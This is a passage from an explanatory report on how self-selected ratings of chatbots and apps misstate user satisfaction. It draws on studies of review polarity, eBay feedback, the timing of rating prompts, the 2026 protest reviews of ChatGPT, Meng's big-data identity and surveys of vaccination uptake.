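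These explanations should apply less to chatbot ratings than to blogs. Anyone who can type a question into a chatbot has the equipment to click a rating button and almost certainly the skill. Lack of access would mostly keep people from using the chatbot at all, which widens the coverage gap instead of lowering the response rate. *The Digital Production Gap in the Algorithmic Era* argues that more access or skills would not be enough even for other kinds of content, because the power of platform owners makes it harder for ordinary people to be heard. That may be right about whose posts find an audience, but it is less obviously relevant to whether someone rates a reply.

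Time and language could still matter for simple ratings. A person working two jobs may skip every request for feedback, and a rating form in an unfamiliar language may put off someone who manages to use the product. People may also doubt that anyone will listen. Kontokosta and Hong suggest that residents who distrust the city or expect no response are less likely to report problems, and that people used to bad conditions may no longer think them worth reporting. A chatbot user who expects poor answers in Zulu could likewise leave them unrated, while an English speaker who rarely sees a mistake might click thumbs-down on the first one.

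### The survey of ChatGPT users

Cooper and Zafiroglu provide some evidence on whether these patterns extend to AI feedback. To find people who had given feedback to ChatGPT, they posted their survey on their own social media accounts, on forums run by OpenAI and by the software sites GitHub, Hugging Face and Kaggle, and on a chat server for ChatGPT enthusiasts. To reach people outside these circles, they also recruited through Prolific, a website where people take studies for pay. Prolific participants had to be fluent in English and have at least ten earlier submissions, and a short screening survey asked about their chatbot use and whether they had given feedback.

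The 526 respondents differed greatly from the general public. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and only 12 were 55 or older. Men made up 63% and women 35%. Over half lived in continental Europe, 16% in Africa and 10% in the United Kingdom, but only 23 lived in North America and nine in Asia. About a fifth worked or had worked in AI, machine learning or data science, and 41% had used tools from these fields before ChatGPT. Most used ChatGPT at least once a week.

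These figures do not show that most people who rate ChatGPT are young men. The forums and Prolific have their own demographic skews, and a survey that recruits mainly young men will find mainly young men regardless of who uses the thumbs buttons. The share of respondents who had used the buttons, 400 out of 526, is also not an estimate of the response rate, because the researchers were looking for people who had given feedback.

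Comparisons within the sample are more useful. Cooper and Zafiroglu measured each association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The association between frequent use and clicking a thumb was weak but statistically significant (0.17). This may simply be because people who read more replies have more chances to rate at least one. The associations with gender (0.08), age (0.06) and region (0.04) were weaker and not statistically significant.

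Finding no clear difference by age or gender is only weak evidence that none exists. With 497 people, these tests could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points between men and women, and a dozen people over 55 are too few to show much about older users. The researchers also chose most of the sample because they had given feedback, which could hide differences between people who give feedback and people who don't. The survey did not compare respondents by income or race, so it does not test the claim that poor and minority users are missing.

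Among people who had clicked a thumb, those who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have also written a comment, and the likelihood varied by region. Neither factor was detectably associated with clicking a thumb. This fits the idea that easier forms of feedback attract a broader group, as the clothing company's reviews and photos also suggest. A company that relies on written feedback to learn what its users want may therefore hear disproportionately from people who already know the technology.

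Only one of the 78 silent users was dissatisfied but thought feedback would make no difference. About a third hadn't known they could give feedback, seven weren't sure how, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. People who distrust technology companies may not have joined the survey, though. Some doubt that anyone listens would be understandable, since only 17 of the 152 people who had sent written comments reported any follow-up from OpenAI.

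The survey may understate language barriers. Twenty-three per cent of respondents reported some barrier to using ChatGPT or submitting feedback, most commonly language or a poor internet connection. Because Prolific participants had to be fluent in English, people with the most serious language difficulties were probably excluded. Younger respondents and those who often followed AI news felt more confident about judging AI systems. Users who don't feel qualified to judge an answer may leave it unrated even when the button is easy to find.

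Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their sample "does not statistically represent any group", whether all ChatGPT users or only those who give feedback. It also captures early adopters, at a time when about one in six American adults had tried ChatGPT. A better sample would have been hard to design because the number and characteristics of the people who had submitted feedback to ChatGPT were not public. Without those figures, outsiders can't compare ChatGPT's raters with its users or work out which groups' ratings need more weight.

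## Why people with strong reactions rate more often

Users who are delighted or furious with a product have more reason to rate it than users who find it acceptable. Ratings therefore over-represent very good and very bad experiences, a pattern known as extremity bias. This bias can distort the average rating even when the raters match all users in age, income and race.

### The J-shaped distribution

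On many shopping sites, a chart of a product's ratings by number of stars looks roughly like the letter J, with some one-star ratings, few in the middle and many five-star ratings. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007) documented this pattern in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, using about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. The average in each category was close to four stars. Among products with at least 20 reviews, more than 90% had more five-star than one-star ratings. Even products that averaged three stars had peaks at both ends, so a middling average usually meant that buyers disagreed rather than that most found the product mediocre.

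Hu and colleagues explain the shape of the ratings in two steps. People mostly buy things they expect to like, so those who would have disliked a product seldom buy it and review it. Among those who do buy it, people with moderate opinions rarely bother to write a review, while those with strong opinions want to "brag or moan".

This invented example combines the steps. Suppose 1,000 people would rate a product as shown in the second column below if they all tried it. The chance of buying it rises from 20% among people who would give it one star to 90% among those who would give it five. Among buyers, 30% of those who would give one or five stars post a rating, compared with 5% of those who would give two or four and 1% of those who would give three.

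| Stars | Everyone | Buyers | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 6 |
| 2 | 200 | 60 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 200 | 2 |
| 4 | 200 | 140 | 7 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 27 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The second step raises the average even though furious and delighted buyers are equally likely to post. Delighted buyers already outnumbered furious ones, and they make up a larger share of the ratings when buyers with moderate opinions post less often. If the buyers' opinions had been symmetric around three stars, the missing moderate ratings would have changed the shape of the distribution but not its average.

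Installing a free chatbot app is the equivalent of buying a product. People who distrust chatbots often do not install one, so they fall into the coverage gap before anyone decides whether to rate.

### Tests of the explanation

To test whether the J shape simply reflects most buyers loving or hating what they buy, Hu and colleagues gave 66 students a randomly chosen music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, and asked them all to review it on a website that resembled Amazon's. The 60 students who did so gave it an average of 3.12 stars, compared with 3.54 on Amazon. Only 3% of them gave it five stars and 7% gave it one, whereas almost half of the Amazon reviews had five stars and 17% had one. Students who felt more strongly about their opinion also said they would be more willing to post it on Amazon (a correlation of 0.62).

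Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one CD on students who had not bought it. Comparing the students' ratings with Amazon reviews therefore can't separate the effect of choosing to buy the CD from the effect of choosing to review it. The students may have had milder feelings about the CD than people who paid for it, and they would then have given fewer extreme ratings even if every Amazon buyer had posted a review.

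Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, ran experiments that separate the choice of what to review from the choice of what to buy. They asked about 300 students to review a restaurant or a book. Half had to review the last one they had visited or read, and the others reviewed one they had reviewed before or would be most likely to review. Everyone was writing about something they had already experienced. Students who could choose gave many more one- and five-star ratings, while ratings of the most recent restaurant or book clustered around four stars. This is good evidence that choosing what to review makes ratings more extreme, whatever the effect of choosing what to buy.

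Schoenmueller and colleagues collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. They measured polarity as the share of ratings at the two ends of the scale, such as one and five stars on a five-star scale. If people used all five levels equally, polarity would be 40%. It was higher than that on more than two thirds of the platforms, including Amazon, but below 30% on RateBeer, MovieLens and Netflix. Almost all platforms had more positive than negative ratings. The J shape had seemed more common than it is because researchers had relied heavily on Amazon.

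Platforms where the typical reviewer had written many reviews had less polarity. This accounted for 39% of the variation in polarity between platforms, though the figure is rough because there were so few platforms. The same pattern appeared within Yelp. When Schoenmueller and colleagues compared the most and least frequent reviewers of the same restaurants, 36% of the frequent reviewers' ratings were ones or fives, compared with 57% for the infrequent reviewers. Frequent reviewers might just eat out more, so the researchers also surveyed 95 Yelp reviewers about their restaurant visits. Those who wrote more reviews tended to review a larger share of the places they visited.

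Infrequent reviewers gave more extreme ratings, but at most of the restaurants the frequent reviewers had the larger share of positive ratings. Selective reviewing therefore seems to explain the shortage of moderate ratings better than it explains why ratings lean positive.

These results complicate the choice between averaging ratings by click and by person, because counting each rater once gives more weight to people who rate only when they feel strongly. If chatbot users behave like Yelp reviewers, someone who rated only one reply in a year probably did so because it was unusually good or bad.

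### Silence on eBay

People with extreme opinions don't always post them. On the auction site eBay, where buyers and sellers could rate each other, unhappy buyers often said nothing. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (2006 working paper, final version 2008), Dellarocas and Wood studied 51,062 rare coin auctions from 2002. Buyers left no feedback in about a third of the auctions, and 99% of the feedback they did leave was positive.

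Dellarocas and Wood sorted the auctions into 25 patterns to estimate what the silent buyers thought. The patterns recorded what each side posted, who posted first and who stayed silent. They then estimated which mix of satisfaction and posting habits most likely produced those patterns. The order of posting helped because a trader who has just received praise is more likely to return it. They concluded that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied.

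If no dissatisfied buyer posted praise, these estimates imply that about 85% of satisfied buyers left feedback but only 3% of dissatisfied ones did. Nearly two thirds of the buyers who left no feedback would then have been dissatisfied. Anyone who ignored these buyers, or assumed they were as satisfied as those who left feedback, would have greatly overestimated satisfaction.

The 78.9% depends on the model, including its assumption that traders who post do so honestly. Later eBay records suggest the same without relying on a model. According to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), of 44 million American transactions in October 2011, 0.39% received negative feedback, while buyers or sellers opened a formal dispute in 1%.

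Dellarocas and Wood found that some traders stayed quiet because they feared that a seller would answer a bad rating with another. Very dissatisfied traders were more likely to post than mildly dissatisfied ones, which is closer to the usual extremity bias. A chatbot cannot give its user a bad rating in return, so this fear should matter much less when people rate chatbots.

### When apps ask for ratings

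Many people rate an app only because it asks them to, and the developer chooses when it asks. Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews* recommends asking after the user has successfully completed a sequence of steps. Its sample code waits until someone has finished a three-step process at least four times. Apple says the delay gives people time to become experienced enough to provide better feedback, but it also means that people who gave up after one bad session never see the request.

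Even among regular users, the timing of a rating request can raise the score. Suppose people give a chatbot app an average of 4.6 stars after a task that went well and 3.6 after one that went badly, and 70% of tasks go well. Asking at random moments would produce an average of 4.3. Asking only after successes would produce 4.6 from the same people.

Companies that advise developers often state this aim openly. Replit, a service for building apps, recommends asking for a review after a win or a new high score, and says that when developers ask matters more than how often. RevenueCat, which sells tools to app developers, describes a "happiness engine" that tracks how people use an app and asks for a review when a positive one is most likely. Google's *CyberAgent maintains high Play store rating* is a success story about a Japanese company that used well-timed prompts to get more positive reviews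 of a game.

The stores restrict how developers ask for ratings. Apple's system shows a user the prompt at most three times in 365 days, and people can turn such requests off. Google also limits how often its prompt appears and bars developers from first asking questions such as "Do you like the app?" Without that rule, an app could send people who answered yes to the store and everyone else to a private complaints form. According to RevenueCat, Apple has begun rejecting apps that request ratings during setup. Some had collected thousands of five-star ratings before people had done anything meaningful with the app.

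These rules prevent the crudest methods but still let developers time the prompt for when a user is likely to be happy. They may also preserve old opinions. According to Apple's design guidance, as quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026), the system shows the prompt only if the user hasn't already given feedback. Someone who gave a chatbot five stars last year and has since come to distrust it would have to change the rating unprompted.

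Prompts can reduce extremity bias, because a request that takes one tap to answer reaches moderately satisfied people who would never have looked for the rating page. Invitations and payments can also draw ratings from people who would not otherwise leave one. A prompt shown after a success may add moderate ratings while also raising the average.

### Fake ratings and campaigns

Some ratings don't come from real experience of the product. Google (2018) distinguishes fake ratings, which include five-star ratings meant to promote an app and one-star ratings meant to damage it, from incentivised ratings, which real people give in exchange for money or goods. Google Play and Apple's App Store both penalise manipulation, and developers who attempt it can be expelled under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*.

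Google reports blocking 160 million spam ratings and reviews in 2025. It also says it prevented an average half-star drop for apps targeted by "review bombing", in which many people post bad ratings at about the same time. Such filtering protects a score from fraud, but a store may find it hard to tell fake accounts from a crowd of real users who are angry about the same thing. A campaign by real users is an extreme case of self-selection, because the event that angers them also determines who rates and when.

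### The one-star reviews of ChatGPT in 2026

On Friday 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement for the Pentagon to use ChatGPT in classified settings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as effectively replacing Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's American store then rose sharply. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported daily changes estimated by the market research company Sensor Tower:

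- On Saturday 28 February, one-star reviews were up 775% on the day before.
- On Sunday they doubled.
- On Monday they rose another 480%, to more than 5,000.

Lee dates the announcement to the Saturday, but eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the company "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday".

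The percentages make the protest sound larger than it was. Working backwards from 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday gives about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. The three days of protest therefore produced roughly 6,300. Lee gives no average rating, but if an app had a million ratings averaging 4.80 stars, that many extra one-star ratings would lower the average only to 4.78. The protest would be hard to notice from the average, even though the 775% increase alone might make a reader think most users had turned against ChatGPT.

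Usage changed far less than the reviews did. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but Lee puts the decline from the previous week at only 2%. Uninstalls rose by 295% on the Saturday, so some people did act on their objections. Most users apparently neither left nor posted a review.

The timing and news coverage strongly suggest that the reviewers were judging OpenAI's decision, since nothing in the reports indicates that ChatGPT's answers got worse that weekend. The wave of reviews is nearly useless as a measure of product quality. It is better evidence of a political attitude, but it shows only that a motivated group held it. Users who approved of the agreement, or didn't care, had no similar reason to open the App Store. Opponents who had never downloaded the app had to download it before they could rate it. The counts therefore can't show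 what share of users objected, let alone what share of the public.

Many of the people angry with OpenAI may have been content to use a competitor's chatbot, so their protest was not necessarily against AI. American downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, when it became the most popular iPhone app in the country.

It is unclear how far anyone organised the reviews. QuitGPT, a boycott group formed after the agreement, says on its website that 4 million people have joined (Pearl, 2026, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*), but joining a boycott is different from posting a review. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and said OpenAI would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. The reviews may have added to the pressure on him, along with the uninstalls and the press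 coverage.

Because Google Play bans political commentary, it may also remove the reviews that come closest to expressing a view on the use of AI.

### Channels that attract complaints

Feedback does not lean positive everywhere. If s is the share of users who are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users rate with probabilities a and b, then

thumbs-up share = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

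Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied. If they are five times as likely to rate as dissatisfied users, the thumbs-up share is 95%. If dissatisfied users are six times as likely to rate, it is 40%. Without knowing how likely each group is to rate, an observer can't tell whether the thumbs-up share is too high or too low.

Some workplace AI tools seem to resemble the second case. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that users give feedback far more often because something broke than because something delighted them. They cite one deployment in which only 34% of the feedback was positive, although the estimated quality was 83%.

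The two-step account suggests why workplace feedback might differ from public star ratings. Employees often use whatever tool their employer buys, so the users include people who would never have chosen it. They can click thumbs up or down at any time, not only at a happy moment. Employees who find a fault also have a reason to report it, since the feedback may reach someone who can fix it, while satisfied employees can keep working without leaving any.

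People who like a product can also complain because they hope to get something fixed. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) examined two software surveys and found that many users who gave high ratings left negative comments. Positive comments were also shorter on average than negative ones. An analyst who read only the comments would have thought these users were much less satisfied than their ratings showed.

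Ratings of AI output can also lean mildly positive. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where an AI system comments on research papers. Users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments they were shown, 407 up and 283 down, or 59% positive. They could also mark a comment as resolved, which they did for 41% of the comments they had voted down but only 24% of those they had voted up. The researchers suspect that people sometimes used the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with. Counting every resolved comment as a success would therefore have recorded some negative reactions as positive.

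## How large the error can be when many ratings are self-selected

When satisfied users are more likely to rate a chatbot than dissatisfied ones, the share of thumbs-up ratings overstates how satisfied users are, and collecting more ratings the same way does not correct the error. Two million ratings can therefore give a worse estimate of users' opinions than a small random survey.

### Why more ratings do not help

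In the formula already given for the thumbs-up share, s is the share of users who are satisfied, a is the probability that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and b is the probability that a dissatisfied user does. The number of users isn't in the formula, so a chatbot with a thousand times as many users but the same s, a and b would have the same error. If a more visible button doubles both a and b, the chatbot gets twice as many ratings but the same thumbs-up share.

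The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of satisfied people divided by the number of dissatisfied ones:

observed odds = true odds × a/b.

For a given true share of satisfied users, the error depends only on the ratio of the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. If 70% of users are satisfied, the true odds are 70/30, or 2.33. If satisfied users are twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied users, the observed odds are 4.67, or 82% positive. Morandi and Viswanathan's workplace example has 34% positive feedback and an estimated quality of 83%. If that estimate is treated as the share of satisfied users, the formula implies that dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to respond.

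### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a more general formula that also works for star ratings:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The error is the average among raters minus the average among all users, and f is the share of users who rate. The middle term, √((1 − f)/f), is 7 when 2% of users rate, 3 when 10% do and 0 when everyone does.

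The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of opinion among all users, which measures how much they disagree. For a yes-or-no opinion it equals √(s(1 − s)). It is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when users are evenly split.

The first term, ρ, is the correlation across all users between having rated and being satisfied. It is positive if satisfied users are more likely to rate than dissatisfied users, and negative if they are less likely. In a random sample it is zero on average, because people's opinions don't affect their chance of selection.

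Meng obtained the identity by rearranging the definition of the error, so it holds however people decide to rate, as long as the recorded answers are their real opinions.

The identity also leads to an effective sample size. A simple random sample of m people has an expected squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the squared error in Meng's identity and cancelling σ² gives

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ².

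Unlike Kish's formula, this one takes account of how raters differ from people who never rate.

### A chatbot with two million ratings

Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users, 70% of them satisfied, and that 2 million rate it once each. Let ρ be 0.05. Then

- error = 0.05 × 7 × 0.458 ≈ 0.16, so the observed share is about 86%;
- effective sample size ≈ 0.02/0.98 × 1/0.05² ≈ 8.

If 86% of the 2 million ratings are positive, then 1.72 million of the 70 million satisfied users left a rating, a rate of about 2.46%. The other 280,000 ratings came from the 30 million dissatisfied users, a rate of about 0.93%. Putting these rates into the formula for the thumbs-up share gives 86% again.

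A random sample of eight people would typically be off by 16 points too, but it could be off in either direction, and its error would tend to shrink as the researcher added people. If the 2 million ratings were collected again in the same way, the result would be off by almost the same amount in the same direction.

The usual margin of error for 2 million random answers is about 0.05 percentage points. An analyst who used it here would report a figure whose error was more than 300 times that margin. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Andrew Gelman objects in *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on his statistics blog, that the bias persists as the sample grows but doesn't increase. Meng replies in the same post that the paradox is that the error bars shrink but don't include the bias.

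The table shows how the ratio of response rates affects the result when 70% of users are satisfied. The effective sample sizes hold for any large number of ratings.

| Satisfied users' chance of rating, relative to dissatisfied users' | Observed positive share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 54% | 8 |
| 1.1 times | 72% | 545 |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 35 |
| 2 times | 82% | 14 |
| 2.64 times (the example above) | 86% | 8 |
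| 5 times | 92% | 4 |

### How large the correlation could be

When only 2% of users rate and 70% of all users are satisfied, the correlation ρ can't exceed about 0.094, which it reaches only if every rating is positive. The example's correlation of 0.05, though small in absolute terms, therefore produces more than half the largest possible upward bias.

Meng found a much smaller value in the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey of Americans, by comparing the votes respondents reported with the official result in each state. Among the roughly 35,800 respondents confirmed as voters by public records, the correlation between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump averaged about −0.005, while for Hillary Clinton it was close to zero. Meng then considered polls with a combined sample of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With a ρ of −0.005,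 their estimate would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400 people.

If ρ were 0.005 for the chatbot, satisfied users would be only about 8% more likely to rate than dissatisfied ones. The observed share would be 71.6%, and the ratings would be about as accurate as a random sample of 800 respondents, which is enough for many purposes. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether ρ is closer to 0.05 or 0.005, because the data include only people who rated. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election revealed the true vote.

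The biostatistician Thomas Louis, also using a ρ of 0.05, calculates that a self-selected sample would have to include 20% of the population, or 20 million of this chatbot's users, to be as accurate as 100 random respondents. This assumes that ρ stays fixed as the response rate rises. If satisfied users remained 2.64 times as likely to rate, ρ would rise to about 0.175. The positive share would still be 86%, and the 20 million ratings would still be only as accurate as eight random respondents. Extra ratings reduce the error if they come disproportionately from users who had been less likely to rate.

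Another statistician, Roderick Little, criticised Meng's emphasis on population size in 2023. As Dominic Ricottone's wiki notes on *The “Law of Large Populations” Does Not Herald a Paradigm Shift* explain, Little writes the error as

(1 − f) × (average among raters − average among non-raters).

In the example, 86.0% of raters and 69.7% of non-raters are satisfied, and 98% of that 16.3-point gap is the same 16-point error. This version shows that a company needs to find out how satisfied its non-raters are, which it could estimate by surveying a random sample of them.

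### Vaccination surveys with a known answer

Researchers can rarely check this kind of error because they don't know what the whole population thinks. Vaccination in the United States was an exception because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three surveys of American adults between January and May 2021.

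The largest survey, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, received about 250,000 responses a week. By May it overestimated the share of adults who had received a first vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. Harvard Gazette's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’* (2021) reports that the survey's estimate was 70%, while the actual share was 53%. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overestimated the share by 14 points. A survey by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos received only about 1,000 responses a week, but Bradley and colleagues found that its error was at most 4.2 points. They estimated that the Facebook survey's 250,000 responses were no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people.

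The CDC's counts had errors too, but even if they were off by as much as 5%, the Facebook survey's error would be between 14 and 20 points, far outside its stated margin.

Facebook had invited a random sample of its active users and weighted their answers, but users still decided whether to respond, as they do with a rating button. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that the median ρ in the American survey was about 0.008. A smaller ρ doesn't necessarily mean more accurate results. In the survey's Indian version, the median ρ was only 0.004, but the median error was 39 points, compared with 13 in the American one. The Indian survey had a tenth as many weekly responses from a much larger population, so the middle term of Meng's identity was far bigger. Its 25,000 weekly responses were typically as informative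 as two from a random sample.

Survey estimates of the vaccination rate in Germany also differed from official figures. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59 with those figures. The estimates ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 too high, and the median absolute error was 9.8 points.

Selection may not account for all of these errors. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped design and run the Facebook survey, defended it in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They pointed out that some unvaccinated people may have claimed to be vaccinated because they felt pressure to give an acceptable answer. The Axios-Ipsos question might have reduced that pressure by letting people answer that they knew someone who had been vaccinated. Meng's identity can't separate false answers from selective responses. It would likewise count one-star reviews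 protesting OpenAI's Pentagon contract as opinions of the app.

### Errors between and within groups

Part of the error in an average rating can come from having too few raters from some groups. Suppose low-income people are 30% of a chatbot's users but 10% of its raters. Of the low-income users, 60% are satisfied, compared with 80% of the others, and within each group the raters are typical. Then

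- true share = 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 80% = 74%;
- observed share = 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80% = 78%.

The average is 4 points above the correct average of 74%. Neither average shows the 20-point gap between the groups, so a company that looked only at an average could miss how much worse its product works for low-income users.

The four-point error is modest given that other users are nearly four times as likely to rate as low-income users. If no low-income users rated, the observed share would be 80%, only 6 points too high. A group's absence from the ratings can affect the group more than it affects the overall average.

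The error can be much larger if raters also differ from non-raters within each group. Suppose that satisfied users in both income groups are twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, and that low-income users still supply 10% of the ratings. The positive share becomes 75% among low-income raters and about 89% among other raters. The overall positive share is then 87.5%, or 13.5 points too high.

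For any set of groups, the error is the sum of two parts:

- between groups: Σ (group's share of raters − its share of users) × true group average;
- within groups: Σ group's share of raters × (average among its raters − true group average).

In the example, the first part of the error is 4 points and the second is 9.5. Reweighting the income groups to their true shares would remove the first part but could not correct the ratings within each group. The gap between the groups also appears to be 14 points instead of 20, so publishing separate scores by income would still understate it.

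The Facebook survey seems to have had both kinds of error. Yang and colleagues report that people without a college education made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the weighted sample. Even if vaccination rates in the two education groups had differed by 30 points, this 18-point shortfall would explain only about 5 of the 17 points of error. The rest must have come from differences within the education groups or from inaccurate answers.

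### When a stable bias leaves trends usable

A biased rating can still show whether users are becoming more or less satisfied, provided the bias stays roughly the same, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high can still show whether someone has gained or lost weight. Reinhart and Tibshirani defended the Facebook survey on these grounds. The survey was meant to detect local outbreaks and changes over time, which required many responses from each area, and they argued that its biases changed only slowly.

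The survey was much better at comparisons than at measuring the overall level. By early May 2021, its ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed closely with the CDC's. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculated that an equally good ranking would have required a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on 27 March, when the survey was close to its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast in the American data from February to May 2021. The survey's estimate of the overall vaccination rate was typically about as accurate as one from 15 random responses, but its estimate of the change from one week to the next was about as accurate as one from 10,000. The survey put the gap between women and men at 5 points when the official figure was 7, about as accurate as an estimate from 2,000 random responses.

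Even so, the weekly changes were typically overestimated by 0.7 points while the true rate was rising by about 3.5 points a week, and small errors in the same direction add up over several months.

A rating can also misstate the size of a change even when each person's chance of responding stays the same. Reinhart and Tibshirani illustrate this with a population split into two equal groups. People in the first group are four times as likely to answer a survey as people in the second. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. If those shares rise to 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, so the survey overstates the 45-point rise by 9 points.

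In the earlier chatbot example, by contrast, ratings would understate a decline in satisfaction. If true satisfaction fell from 70% to 60% while satisfied users remained 2.64 times as likely to rate, the observed share would fall only from 86% to 80%. Comparing odds avoids this problem because the unknown ratio a/b cancels out, so the true and observed odds both fall by 36%.

That calculation fails if the ratio changes. If satisfaction stayed at 70% but satisfied users went from 2.64 to 1.7 times as likely as dissatisfied users to leave a rating, the observed share would also fall from 86% to 80%. This could happen if the company stopped asking for ratings after successful tasks. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell this change from a real drop in satisfaction.

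Election polls show that people's willingness to respond can change quickly. Gelman, Goel and colleagues studied the 2012 American presidential campaign in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, partly by questioning the same people repeatedly, and found that campaign events changed who answered polls more than how people planned to vote. According to *Don't believe the bounce* (2016), fewer than 2% of respondents to their Xbox survey changed their preference in the final month. About two thirds of the apparent swings in the polls, including Mitt Romney's surge after the first debate, came from changes in how many Democrats and Republicans responded. Gelman explains that supporters are more willing to answer when their candidate is doing well, which makes small changes in opinion look large.

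The Facebook survey's trend eventually became inaccurate as well. *Unrepresentative big surveys* reports that both the Facebook survey and the Household Pulse Survey showed vaccination levelling off from late July 2021, while the CDC's figures kept rising. By late November the surveys' estimates overlapped with the CDC's, but only because the CDC's figures had risen to meet estimates that had been too high for months. The overlap didn't show that the samples had become representative.

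The bias in a chatbot's ratings could shift in the same way after a successful launch or a scandal. Enthusiasts might rate a new model in its first week, and the score would then fall as more typical users added their ratings, even if nobody changed their mind.

Comparing products by their ratings requires response behaviour to be similar across them. Suppose 70% of chatbot A's users are satisfied and 80% of chatbot B's are. If satisfied users are three times as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate A, but only 1.2 times as likely to rate B, A scores 87.5% and B scores 83%, even though a larger share of B's users are satisfied. Similar response behaviour is more plausible when a company randomly assigns users to two versions of the same chatbot, with the same buttons and prompts, than when outsiders compare a workplace assistant with a consumer app. Even in the randomised case, behaviour could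 differ if one version's friendlier tone made satisfied users more inclined to click thumbs-up.

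## Whether app-store ratings match public opinion about AI

ChatGPT's app averages 4.8 stars out of five in the two main app stores, while most Americans say that AI is developing too fast. This contrast alone doesn't show that the ratings are biased, because raters and poll respondents are different groups answering different questions.

### ChatGPT's scores

In mid-2026, Apple's App Store page for *ChatGPT* showed 4.8 stars from 8.3 million ratings. *ChatGPT Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, from the software directory Tools.us.org, recorded 4.8 stars from 67.3 million Google Play ratings on 5 November 2026. That count is plausible because Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks app-store data, counted 46.7 million in May, with about 830,000 more arriving each week. At that rate, the total would reach about 67 million after another 24 weeks.

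If an app's average rating is 4.8, at least nine in ten raters must have given it four or five stars, ignoring rounding and the extra weight that Google gives to recent ratings. A three-star rating is two stars below the maximum, so if more than 10% of raters had given three stars or fewer, the average would be below 4.8.

Most ChatGPT users have probably not rated the app. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) attributes the 1 billion figure to the research company Sensor Tower, and the 75.6 million ratings on the two pages equal less than 8% of it. Including ratings from other countries, which Apple counts separately, would raise the percentage, but excluding people who rated the app and no longer use it would presumably lower it.

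ChatGPT's 67 million ratings on Google Play probably come from users worldwide, even though Google shows each country its own score. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center study (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT. That is roughly 120 million people, so more than half of them would have had to rate it on Google Play alone for all the ratings to be American.

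### What the polls find

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults from a randomly recruited panel about the pace of AI development (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the poll, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

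Gottfried and colleagues had asked nearly the same question in February, but let people answer that they weren't sure, and 16% did. Only 19% chose the right pace and 2% too slow, while 63% still chose too fast. The extra option seems to have drawn people almost entirely from the favourable answers.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys. All five found more negative views than positive ones, although the percentages varied greatly with the wording of the questions. Three of the five appear below with the other two polls.

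| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults surveyed | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 5,119 | Negative for society over 20 years, 40% | Positive, 16% | Gottfried and colleagues |
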